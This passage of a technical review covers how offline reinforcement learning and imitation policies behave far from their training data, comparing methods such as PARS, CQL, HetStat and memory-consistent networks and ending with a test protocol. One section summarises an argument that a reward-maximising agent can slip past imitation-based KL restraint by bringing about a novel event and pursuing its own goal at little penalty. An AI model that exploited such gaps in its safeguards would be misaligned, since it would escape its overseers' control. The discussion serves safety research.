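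The experiments support the argument. On recordings of a walking robot, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the estimates stable, while weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) had little effect. Batch normalisation worked well at first, but SEEM later rose and the estimates oscillated.

Yue and colleagues added layer normalisation to Diffusion-QL, a method that trains a diffusion policy under a constraint to stay near the recorded actions. On AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, this raised the average score over six datasets from 29.6 to 80.8. (On D4RL, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.) In one large maze, the original method with a weak constraint scored fairly well at first, but then its value estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. A strong constraint kept the estimates stable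 but also scored zero, because the recorded behaviour was too poor to copy. With normalisation, the weak constraint was enough to keep the estimates stable.

Layer normalisation helped most when recordings were scarce. With 1% of the recordings for nine robot tasks, estimates diverged for every method tested, including those designed to be cautious. Layer normalisation raised the total score of conservative Q-learning, described below, from about 50 to about 300, which is still an average of only about 33 per task. With all the recordings, it made little difference.

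### Why the chosen action still sits at the boundary

Value estimates that have stopped exploding can still be highest where there are no data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduces the method PARS, separates untried actions by whether they lie inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. If the recorded actions in a state are −0.4 and 0.6, then 0.2 is inside the hull and 0.9 is outside. The critic has data on both sides of 0.2 but on only one side of 0.9, so at 0.9 it tends to continue the trend from the edge of the data.

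The researchers trained critics on targets that used the recorded next action instead of the policy's choice. This removes the feedback loop, so any remaining problem comes from how the critic extrapolates. They then found the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The table gives the average length of these action vectors as a fraction of the maximum allowed.

| Recordings | Recorded actions | Highest-rated, no layer normalisation | Highest-rated, with layer normalisation |
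|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A share of 0.99 means that nearly every component of the action is at its limit, so the policy would push almost every motor as hard as it can. Layer normalisation barely changed this. It provably makes the output level off eventually, but actions stop at 1, and if the critic is still rising even gently there, its maximum is at the boundary. These actions aren't necessarily bad, since a hard push is sometimes right. But the same result on four such different tasks suggests that the choice of action reflects the critic's trend rather than evidence about the action.

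The hull is harder to define in tasks with continuous states, because the recordings almost never contain the same state twice and the hull for a single state would usually be a single point. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pooling the actions from the nearest recorded states, so the hull depends on how many neighbours are included.

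### Choosing the far value on purpose

PARS makes two changes to the critic so that its estimates decrease outside the hull. The first combines layer normalisation with multiplying every reward by a constant, up to 1,000 in some experiments. Multiplying rewards doesn't change which policy is best. In the theory of very wide networks, it shouldn't change the shape of the critic either, because the average trained output is proportional to the targets. Any benefit must therefore come from changes in the network's features, which are fixed in that theory.

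The PARS paper reports such a change in small networks trained on a cone-shaped function, using only points within 0.5 of the origin. With rewards multiplied by 100, the kernel between a point at the edge of the data and points beyond it was much lower than without scaling. Corrections that raised the estimates inside the data therefore had less effect outside it, where the outputs stayed closer to their starting value of zero. The cone keeps rising outside the data, so these lower outputs are more cautious but less accurate.

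Defaulting to estimates near zero is cautious only if the values in the data are positive. If a robot loses a point for every second it takes, all true values are negative, so an untried action with an estimate near zero looks better than any recorded one. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest shifting the rewards until they are positive overall.

The second change is a penalty on actions that no robot could take. If the permitted range is −1 to 1, PARS samples actions at least 100 or 1,000 times beyond it and trains the critic to return the lowest possible value there:

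loss = average of (Q(s, a) − y)² + α · average of (Q(s, a_far) − Q_min)²

The first average is over the recordings and the second over the impossible actions a_far. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and Q_min is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ, multiplied by the reward scale. If the lowest reward is −1 and γ is 0.99, Q_min is −100 before scaling. The penalised actions are far outside the permitted range because the network also has to fit the recordings. Performance fell when the researchers penalised actions close to that range, probably because this distorted the estimates for possible actions.

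The paper's sample code penalises only actions whose components are all too large. These actions lie in roughly the same directions as the corners of the permitted range, where the table's highest-rated actions are. An action with only one extreme component gets no direct penalty.

The convergence proof for PARS applies to an idealised version that assigns Q_min to every action outside the hull. The real critic is given this value only at distant points, and the proof doesn't determine how its output falls between the hull and those points. Experiments are needed to check whether the output is low enough at action 1.

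The results were strongest on the mazes. The table shows average scores without any new experience and after 300,000 further steps in which the agent could act.

| Tasks | Best earlier method, recordings only | PARS, recordings only | Best earlier method, after acting | PARS, after acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 60.6 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 95.2 |
| Robot hand | 75.0 | 79.9 | 102.5 | 113.2 |
| Walking, hopping and running | 76.3 | 77.3 | 96.4 | 111.6 |

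On the two datasets from the largest maze, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4 after training without acting in the maze, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 22.4. On the walking, hopping and running tasks, the difference was only one point. PARS also used 4 to 10 critics and chose from about ten settings, so the gains don't come from the two changes alone. The researchers tested the two changes separately. With layer normalisation, performance rose with the reward scale, and adding the penalty raised it further. Without layer normalisation, the penalty helped less at large reward scales than at small ones.

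### Keeping the policy near the data

*SMAC* (2026) groups most other remedies into three kinds: keeping the policy's actions close to the recorded ones, restricting which actions can enter the target, and lowering the estimates for untried actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues took the first approach with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). One network learns to propose actions like those in the recordings, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one the critic rates highest. Kumar and colleagues argue that matching the recorded behaviour too closely is needlessly restrictive, because if the recordings come from someone who acted almost at random, a policy that has to match their frequencies will too. Their method, BEAR, instead lets the policy choose any action that was reasonably likely in the recordings, without having to choose it equally often. Allowing more actions makes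 better policies possible but also means relying on more untested value estimates, and their error bound has a separate term for each effect.

The simplest version is TD3+BC, from *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It trains the policy with one added term, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. PARS builds on this method.

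A constraint on the policy doesn't change the critic's outputs for actions far from the data, so it works only if it keeps the policy from reaching those actions. The one-state loop shows how tight the constraint may have to be. If the policy can move only as far as 0.65, the estimates still grow by a factor of 0.99 × 0.65/0.6, or about 1.07, per refit. They stop growing only if the action stays below 0.606. The constraint can usually be looser with real critics, because they aren't straight lines through zero. Still, slow growth under a weak constraint fits what Yue and colleagues saw in the large maze.

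The constraint can also fail as the policy improves. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy shifts towards actions the critic overrates, and because the critic is less reliable there, the policy shifts further. The paper proposes training one model to suggest actions and using the critic only to choose among them, so that the critic's errors no longer affect which actions the model suggests.

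### Leaving untried actions out of the target

Gulcehre and colleagues compute the target from the next action in the recordings, so the critic estimates the value of the recorded behaviour. The program picks the highest-rated action only when it is used after training. In the one-state loop, the target for 0.6 becomes 0.99 times its own estimate, so the estimates shrink. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also uses only recorded actions in its targets, but it gives more weight to those with high estimates, so it learns values closer to those of the best recorded behaviour.

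These targets remove the feedback loop but don't change how the critic extrapolates. The straight critic in the loop still rates action 1 highest even as it shrinks, and the table of action lengths came from critics trained with these targets. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss that pushes every other action's estimate below that of the recorded action, and pushes harder when the recording comes from a successful episode. IQL instead avoids the problem by training its policy to imitate the better recorded actions.

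The PARS paper also tested its two changes on IQL. On one dataset from the largest maze, reward scaling with layer normalisation raised the score from 13.3 to 36.6, and adding the penalty on impossible actions raised it only to 37.3. The small second gain makes sense, since IQL doesn't evaluate the critic on untried actions.

### Lowering the estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), changes the critic's outputs for untried actions that the policy could take. It adds a penalty to the critic's loss, which *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) writes as

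log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions

The sum runs over sampled actions. Suppose a recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has an estimate of 8. The penalty is about 3.05, and it pushes the untried estimate down with a strength of 0.95. When that estimate falls to 2, the strength drops to 0.05. The penalty therefore acts mainly on untried actions that look better than the recorded ones. The ordinary loss keeps the recorded estimates "anchored", as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts it.

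The CQL paper proves that, under certain conditions, the critic's average estimate over the policy's actions is no higher than their true average value. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. In practice, CQL samples actions from the policy and uniformly between −1 and 1, and pushes down the critic's estimates for them. These samples cover the region where PARS relies on the network's estimates to fall smoothly.

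CQL's penalty can lower estimates only at a limited rate, which may explain why they could still diverge in the experiments with 1% of the recordings. In the one-state loop, if the ordinary loss is half the squared error and the penalty has weight α, the penalty lowers w at a rate of at most 0.4α. Bootstrapping raises w at a rate of 0.234w, so the penalty can't stop the growth once w exceeds about 1.7α. The limit is less severe for real networks, because a flexible critic can lower the estimate for action 1 without changing the one for action 0.6.

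Lowering the value estimates of all untried actions can also make a method miss the best action. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) examined the two most common states in one set of recordings. The best action was untried in both states, inside the convex hull in one and slightly outside it in the other.

| Method | How it handles untried actions | What it assumes about them |
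|---|---|---|
| BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC | Keeps the policy near the recordings | Their estimates can be wrong if the policy stays away |
| IQL | Leaves them out of the targets and imitates good recorded actions | The recordings contain good enough actions |
| CQL | Lowers high estimates within the permitted range | An untried action that looks better than the recorded ones is probably overrated |
| PARS | Scales rewards and sets a low value far beyond the range | The estimates fall smoothly between the hull and the distant penalty |

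### Using nearby untried actions

Yang and colleagues accept some extrapolation but limit how much of it enters the target. Their method, CSDG, first computes a value V(s′) from recorded actions, as IQL does. It then perturbs the policy's action by a small and a larger random amount, averages the critic's estimates for the two results to get S(s′), and uses the target

y = r + γ[V(s′) + λ(S(s′) − V(s′))]

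The target excludes untried actions when λ = 0 and depends entirely on them when λ = 1. Intermediate values of λ worked best, as did moderate perturbations. On the two hardest mazes, the average score was 58.6 with the best perturbation size and 40.1 with the largest one tested. These results support the view that a critic's estimates are useful a short distance from the data and become misleading further out.

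They prove that exact updates of this kind always converge, and that the result differs from the one with λ = 0 by at most γλe/(1 − γ), where e is the largest remaining gap between S and V. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.25, this bound is about 25e. Exact updates change each action's value separately, but updating a network changes many at once. In the one-state loop with λ = 0.25 and an average perturbed action of 0.7, the straight critic's estimates still grow by about 3% per refit.

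CSDG scored a total of 445.8 on six AntMaze datasets, the highest in its own comparison, which did not include PARS. PARS totaled 534.9 on the same six, so CSDG, the newer method, has not replaced it on these tasks. The gap doesn't show that PARS's distant penalty is better than CSDG's limited correction, because the two teams tuned their methods separately and PARS uses more critics.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) gives an exact formula for how an infinitely wide ReLU critic's estimates change between target updates, even when the batches of recorded data change. The paper's critic learned stably in a small grid world, but its agent could collect new data. The theory also scales every input to the same length, so an untried action can't have a larger input than the recorded ones.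 The paper therefore doesn't show what such a critic would do with a fixed set of recordings and actions far outside it.

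## How to choose the far output and check it

What a network should output far from its training data depends on what the network is for. A robot arm that learns by trial and error in an empty cell can take random actions in unfamiliar states, because mistakes do little harm there and a lucky success is useful. A program that reads medical scans should abstain and leave unfamiliar scans to a doctor. If its outputs revert to a constant on such scans, a suitable loss can make it abstain. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is. But a drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash, so engineers have to work out in advance how these machines can stop safely. Using the nearest demonstrated action makes sense when the right action changes slowly with the state, for example when an object is slightly further from a gripper than in any demonstration.

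Layer normalisation limits the network's output, but training still determines its value far from the training data. To choose that value, a designer needs a model that returns to a known prior there, as some Gaussian processes do.

### A policy that returns to its prior

Watson and colleagues built such a policy by changing the last layer of an ordinary network, to avoid the collapse to the action limits that they saw in standard policies. They call it HetStat, short for "heteroscedastic stationary". ("Heteroscedastic" means that the spread of the output varies with the input.) The last layer computes z = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features for state s, and the action is tanh(z). The weights w follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance C, so z is Gaussian too:

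mean of z = μ·φ(s)

variance of z = φ(s)ᵀCφ(s)

The features are stationary, meaning that the similarity k(s, s′) = φ(s)·φ(s′) depends only on the difference between the two states. Before training, μ is zero and C is the identity matrix, so z has mean 0 and variance k(s, s). This variance is the same everywhere, because the difference between a state and itself is always zero. ReLU features grow with the input, so they don't give a constant variance.

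Suppose the recordings contain states s₁ to s_n with target values for z, and the noise in those targets has variance τ². Let K hold the similarities between every pair of recorded states, let B = (K + τ²I)⁻¹, and let u be B times the list of targets. Bayes' rule then gives μ = Σ uᵢφ(sᵢ) and C = I − Σ Bᵢⱼφ(sᵢ)φ(sⱼ)ᵀ. Substituting these into the two formulas above gives

mean of z = Σ uᵢ k(s, sᵢ)

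variance of z = k(s, s) − Σ Bᵢⱼ k(s, sᵢ) k(s, sⱼ)

Every term that training adds to the mean and variance is multiplied by the similarity between the new state and a recorded one. If similarity fades to zero with distance, the mean returns to 0 and the variance to its prior value. Stationarity, which means that similarity depends only on the difference between the states, doesn't guarantee this. For example, cos(s − s′) is stationary but oscillates without fading.

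The return can be fast. For example, suppose the only recorded state has a target of 1 with a noise variance of 0.01, and the similarity is the squared exponential exp(−d²/2), which has a width of 1. At distance d from that state, the mean is exp(−d²/2)/1.01 and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01.

| Distance | Mean of z | Variance of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.636 |
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.982 |
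| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9999 |

At distance 3, the recording has almost no influence, and the policy draws z from nearly the same distribution as before training. Applying tanh to these draws spreads the actions fairly evenly between −1 and 1. About 14% of them are below −0.9 or above 0.9, compared with 10% for a perfectly even spread.

### Building the features from waves

The squared-exponential similarity corresponds to an infinite list of features, so a network can only approximate it. The usual method is random Fourier features. For a single input, draw m random frequencies v₁ to v_m from a Gaussian with variance 1, and use the features cos(vⱼs)/√m and sin(vⱼs)/√m. Because cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B), the similarity between two states is

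φ(s)·φ(s′) = (1/m) Σ cos(vⱼ(s − s′))

This average depends only on the difference between the states, and it equals 1 when they are the same. The waves line up when the states are close and increasingly cancel as the states move apart. With infinitely many frequencies, the average is exp(−d²/2).

With finitely many frequencies, the waves never cancel completely. Far from the data, the mean of z keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√(2m), where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. In the one-recording example, 100 frequencies leave fluctuations of about 0.07. But two recordings only 0.1 apart, with targets of 1 and −1, require a much longer μ, and the fluctuations grow to about 0.47. A policy that has to reproduce abrupt changes in action therefore needs many more frequencies to get close to its prior far from the data. The variance can also be too small there. A hundred frequencies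 give 200 features, and if the recordings are varied enough to determine all 200 weights, the variance is small everywhere.

Watson and colleagues apply the waves to the output of an ordinary network, rather than to the raw state, so that the policy can learn complicated behaviour. They recommend feeding fewer than about 20 numbers into the wave layer, because distance becomes less meaningful in high dimensions. They also train the random frequencies, although the theory assumes that these stay fixed. This made the cloned policy much better, and they report that the distribution of the frequencies changed little. Still, the result is an approximation that the proof for infinitely many features doesn't cover, so it needs testing.

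### A reward that needs the return to the prior

Watson and colleagues needed this architecture for coherent soft imitation learning, a method that improves a cloned policy through further practice. The method derives its reward from the cloned policy instead of using a hand-written one.

The derivation starts with an agent that maximises reward but pays a penalty, weighted by α, for departing from a prior policy p. Its best policy q is proportional to p(a|s)·exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the value of taking action a in state s. Taking logarithms gives

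Q(s, a) = α log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s)

where V(s) depends only on the state. The immediate reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average of V at the next state s′, so

r(s, a) = α log(q/p) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The V terms change how soon the agent receives credit but not which policy is best, so α log(q/p) can serve as the reward on its own. If q is the cloned policy, that policy is already optimal for this reward, and the agent can start practicing from it.

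In demonstrated states, this reward is positive for the demonstrator's action and negative for very different ones. In unfamiliar states it should be zero for every action, because the demonstrator never showed what to do there. The logarithm is zero for every action only if q equals p, so the cloned policy has to return to its prior in those states.

Suppose p is uniform between −1 and 1, so its density is 0.5. If the cloned policy's density at a demonstrated action is 8, the reward is α log 16, or about 2.8α. Now suppose that in some unfamiliar state the policy puts 99% of its probability between −1 and −0.9. Its average density there is 9.9, which gives a reward of about 3.0α. The agent would get more reward by leaving the road and steering hard left than by driving as the demonstrator did.

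The approximate return was not always enough. The researchers also lowered the reward on actions the agent took during practice, so that it couldn't exploit leftover errors in the network. This helped most when there were few demonstrations. In tasks with a goal, they subtracted a constant to make every reward negative, because an agent that collects positive rewards may avoid finishing. An unfamiliar state then gets a negative reward, but a smaller penalty than a very wrong action in a familiar state.

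One test used a small grid world, where a table stores the policy and the policy reverts exactly to the prior away from the training data. The agents trained without wind and were then tested with a random wind that pushed them off course. The expert scored 0.052, the policy trained with the coherent reward 0.044 and the plain cloned policy 0.002, although all three had scored the same without wind. Some older methods that learn a reward did about as well as the coherent reward, so the result supports learned rewards in general more than this formula.

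### What the robot experiments found

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, used a HetStat policy for reinforcement learning with ordinary task rewards. Their agent starts from a cloned policy and maximises

average of Q(s, a) − α·KL(π ‖ π_BC)

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy π differs from the cloned policy, π_BC. If π_BC is uniform in an unfamiliar state, the penalty on this divergence favours a wide spread of actions, so the agent explores. If π_BC has collapsed to an action limit, the penalty holds the agent there. Rudner and colleagues found this problem with the door-opening hand.

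The tests covered 11 simulated manipulation tasks, such as using a hammer, placing a can and making coffee. The agent received a reward only for success, and most tasks had 200 demonstrations. Over ten random seeds per task, the HetStat policy was clearly better than a standard network in 6 of the 11 tasks. In the can task, the strongest competing methods needed about a million more steps to reach the same performance. The advantage depended on how well the cloned policy performed. In two tasks where that policy succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time, XQCfD did little better than the same algorithm trained on the demonstrations without cloning.

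The researchers also measured the condition number of the loss that trains the policy, which is the ratio of its steepest to its shallowest curvature. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high. On the can task, the only one where they measured it, the ratio was about 100 times lower with HetStat, which they attribute to the policy's consistent predictions in unfamiliar states. There is good evidence that HetStat helps learning, but comparing success rates can't separate the benefit of exploring in unfamiliar states from that of an easier optimisation problem.

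Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied the coherent reward to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. They froze π0.5, trained a small HetStat policy beside it and had the robot carry out the average of the two models' actions. The success rate rose from 14% to 92% on a threading task and reached at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks. On the sixth, a long assembly task, the method made little progress, but the competing methods got worse. A real robot learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly in about 28 minutes of practice. When π0.5 was instead trained on the same number of extra demonstration samples, it succeeded only about 50% of the time.

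Only part of this system returns to a chosen prior. Suppose π0.5 outputs −1 in an unfamiliar state, while the small policy has returned to a uniform distribution. Their average is then spread between −1 and 0, so half of π0.5's default remains. In unfamiliar states, the stationary part makes the learned reward neutral, but not the robot's action.

### When the features make a strange state look familiar

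A HetStat policy measures distance between the features that enter its wave layer. If the earlier layers map a strange state close to the features of recorded states, the policy acts as confidently as it would in a recorded one. The classifier that placed dogs among the cats had this problem. Palenicek and colleagues write that applying the waves to a network's features preserves stationarity, which is true of the prior, since its variance is the same for every input. After training, however, the policy returns to that prior only if the features also move away from the recorded ones.

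Watson and colleagues' training method does not ensure that the features keep unlike inputs apart. It trains the features only to predict the demonstrator's average action, and it prevents the part that learns the spread from changing them. Liu and colleagues, who called the general problem feature collapse, restrict the earlier layers so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs. Watson and colleagues left out this restriction because it can make the fit worse, and found that their policy still approximately returned to its prior. However, the plot they point to has only one state variable, and a network can merge unlike inputs in far more ways when the inputs are images.

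Large raw inputs can cause the same failure. In an unnormalised ReLU network, the features usually keep moving along a ray, so the policy eventually returns to its prior. Tanh units or layer normalisation make the features level off, and the policy then settles on its output for those features. Scherer and colleagues' policy uses layer normalisation, so a very large input may not return it to its prior.

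Even if a policy returns exactly to its prior far from the data, its actions there are only as good as that prior. A uniform prior over actions suits a robot arm that should explore, but it is dangerous in a car, which would draw a new steering command from the whole range ten times a second. Subtracting a function m(s) from the targets before training, and adding it back afterwards, makes the mean return to m(s) instead, which could be gentle braking. A small prior variance keeps the action close to that choice. Alternatively, the program can hand control to a separate stopping routine when the variance is near its prior value. Both methods require someone to know what the car should do when its policy has no relevant data.

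### Tying outputs to stored demonstrations

Memory-consistent networks look like a direct way to get the nearest demonstrated action. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, store a sample of the demonstrations and compute

f(x) = e^(−λd)·a_near + L(1 − e^(−λd))·σ(g(x))

Here d is the distance from x to the nearest stored state, a_near is the action stored with it, g is an ordinary network, and σ is a function like tanh. The actions lie between −L and L. At a stored state the output is exactly the stored action, and λ sets how quickly the network's influence grows as d increases.

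Far from the data, the formula gives the stored action little weight, contrary to what the name suggests. At λd = 3, the weight is only 5%. If the stored action is −0.5, L is 1 and σ(g(x)) has reached its limit of 1, the output is 0.925. The method keeps the output within the action range, but the network largely determines the action far from the data, as with a plain tanh head. Setting λ to zero would reduce the policy to a lookup of the nearest stored action at any distance.

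The paper also proves a limit on how much reward the policy can lose compared with the expert. This limit depends on the distance from the most isolated state to its nearest stored state. In a 200-step task with the other constants set to 1, it is tighter than the trivial limit of one unit of reward per step only if λ times that distance is below 0.005, so for most tasks it gives no useful guarantee in practice.

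The experimental results are better than the theory. Across ten tasks in robot manipulation and driving, adding memories improved every kind of network the researchers tried. With 25 human demonstrations of hammering, a simple network with memories scored 262, while the closest competing method scored −11. Storing 10% to 20% of the data worked best. The stored actions matter only near the demonstrations, so the gains probably come from correcting small deviations before they grow.

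### Widening the actions where demonstrations are scarce

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, start from a problem with ordinary cloning: a policy that has seen one action in a state may never try another, so later practice can't reveal a better one. When a table stores the policy, their remedy is to choose action a in state s with probability

(T(s, a) + 1) / (T(s) + A)

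where T counts recordings and A is the number of possible actions. With four actions and a single recording, the recorded action gets 40% and the others 20% each. After 100 recordings of the same action, it gets 97%. A state with no recordings gets a uniform distribution. The finished policy mixes a small share of this distribution with the ordinary cloned one. The researchers prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as plain cloning, up to a constant factor. Adding equal noise in every state works less well, because it also spoils states where the right action is clear.

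Robots have continuous states, so the practical version estimates uncertainty with an ensemble. The researchers train many networks on resampled copies of the demonstrations, measure how much the networks' predictions differ at each recorded state, and add noise of that size to the recorded action. A diffusion policy then learns from the noisy actions. Because the noise is added only at demonstrated states, this version lacks the table version's uniform fallback in unseen states. The diffusion policy's output there still depends on its architecture and training.

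The method works well for its intended purpose. On 16 simulated household tasks, its policies succeeded 23.5% of the time before further learning, compared with 22.2% for ordinary cloning. The researchers then had each policy make 2,000 practice attempts, trained a critic on the results and used it to pick the best of several proposed actions. The method's success rate rose to 63.4%, compared with 36.3% for ordinary cloning and 47.6% with equal noise everywhere.

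A swap experiment on a lifting task helps explain the gain. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary policy collected the practice data and the new one proposed the final actions, and 29.4% when the roles were reversed. The gain therefore seems to come from giving the critic more actions to choose from rather than from better exploration.

### Making the input no longer far

Another option is to change the input so that unfamiliar cases look like familiar ones. For the steering network, one line of code can replace any offset above 1 metre with 1 and any offset below −1 with −1. At 10 metres the original network then returns −1.25, its command at the edge of the data, instead of −14.75. The version trained on the driver who eased off returns −0.85 and no longer steers the wrong way. Limiting the input works with any action head and needs no retraining. But with several inputs, limiting each one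 separately doesn't prevent unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

In *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning*, Doshi, Bagatella and Coros (2024) use the geometry of manipulation to do this for robot arms. They first measure every position and orientation from the gripper instead of from a fixed point in the room, so the network receives the same input for picking up a cube anywhere on the table. Then, in the network's input, they move any object further than a distance λ from the gripper to distance λ in the same direction. If λ is 20 centimetres, a cube 80 centimetres away is recorded as 20 centimetres away, and the network receives the true distance only once the gripper is closer than that.

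The changes improved both simple networks and diffusion policies on some unfamiliar problems, in simulation and in a pushing task on a real robot. They rely on the demonstrator's response to a distant object depending only on the object's direction, and if λ is too small, the policy loses information it needs. If the cube was in front of the gripper in every recording, a cube behind the gripper is still unfamiliar.

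The choice of input coordinates can matter more than the network's weights. Aguilar and colleagues tested TabPFN, the pretrained model that reads a table of examples, on the sine function beyond its training interval. With the same weights, its error was 226.2% when the input was x and 0.1% when the inputs were sin x and cos x. Sine and cosine map distant inputs to values like those in the training data, but a logarithm only compresses the distance. On x², TabPFN still had an error of 85.4% when the researchers gave it the logarithms that turn the curve into a straight line.

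Choosing the wrong coordinates can cause large errors far from the training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 and tested between 2 and 10. Linear regression on the logarithms of both x and y had a test error of 3.2%. Taking the logarithm of y alone, which assumes exponential growth, gave an error of 3.2% within the training interval but more than 9,999% outside it. The choice of coordinates therefore assumes a relationship between x and y that a low training error can't confirm.

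| Method | Output far from the data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary features | The chosen prior, if the features also move away | Many wave features, and a prior that suits the task |
| Memory-consistent network | The network's own output, within fixed limits | Storing and searching demonstrations |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | Not specified in the practical version | Training an ensemble |
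| New coordinates | The output for the matching familiar input | Knowing which inputs ought to match |

### Can an imitator guide an agent in new situations?

XQCfD and similar methods use a cloned policy to restrain an agent that maximises reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this restraint is unreliable in novel situations, even if the cloned policy comes from an ideal Bayesian imitator.

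Their imitator assigns weights to a vast range of hypotheses about how a trusted person behaves, with more weight on simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person always acts sensibly, and another is that the person acts sensibly until some event that has never happened and then pursues some simple goal. Both fit the recordings equally well, so more recordings without that event can't show which is right. The second hypothesis gets less weight only because describing the event and the goal takes extra information.

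If this description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis roughly a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that brings about the event and pursues the goal pays a total KL penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues, because its own behaviour soon makes the second hypothesis the better predictor. Over 10,000 steps, this is 0.002 bits per step. A penalty this small will do little to restrain an agent whose reward differs from what people want. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the effect could matter in practice.

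The calculation doesn't apply directly to a HetStat policy that has no memory of the episode so far. If ten actions are equally likely under the prior, an agent that always takes the same one incurs a penalty of 3.3 bits per step, or 33,000 bits over 10,000 steps. The penalty is the same whether that action is harmless or disastrous, so a uniform prior doesn't help the agent avoid disastrous actions.

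One reply is that reinforcement learning has the same limit. If people can judge from past rewards what would be good in a new situation, they can probably also judge from past behaviour what would be normal there. The counterargument is that judgements of outcomes apply to more new situations than examples of behaviour do. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to find the steps to it, so an agent confined to normal steps would be much less useful. This is a good argument about usefulness, but allowing abnormal steps is less safe because it gives the agent more ways to exploit a flawed reward.

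Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. For example, if one hypothesis gives braking 90% and accelerating 10%, and another gives the reverse, each action gets 10% and the imitator asks for help in the other 80% of cases. This avoids guessing, but the proposal is theoretical, and it needs a person who can answer in time and who understands the new situation well enough to help.

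### A short test protocol

All of these methods still need testing. Before starting, the designer should write down the intended far output, the error allowed around it and the distance from the training data by which the output has to reach it. If the policy returns a distribution, the designer should do this for its spread as well as its mean.

1. Follow rays. Start from recorded states and move the raw input in random directions, and along each input separately, to 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the spread of the data. The model fails if the output on any ray is outside the allowed error beyond the chosen distance, or is still drifting at the end. Don't average over rays, because outputs that run away in opposite directions can average to zero. If 300 random rays all pass, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such rays would fail.
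2. Vary the content at a fixed size. For images, use other scenes, scrambled patches and added objects, with brightness and contrast adjusted to match the training images. For lists of measurements, take each value from a different recording, so that only the combination is new, and discard combinations that are still ordinary states. The model fails if it gives a confident output that differs from the intended one. If its features for such an input are close to recorded ones, the earlier layers have merged the two, and changing the last layer won't help.
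3. Repeat over seeds and activations. Train at least five copies with different seeds, then replace ReLU with tanh and train again. The design fails if any copy fails the first two tests. If the far output depends on the activation, the designer has not really chosen it.
4. Run the policy from displaced states. Start it further and further from the demonstrations and let it act. It fails if it hits something, or if it neither returns to familiar states nor reaches its intended fallback within a set time. Use small steps and go beyond the largest disturbance the machine could meet. The steering network trained on the driver who eased off, for example, recovers from 2 metres but not from 3.
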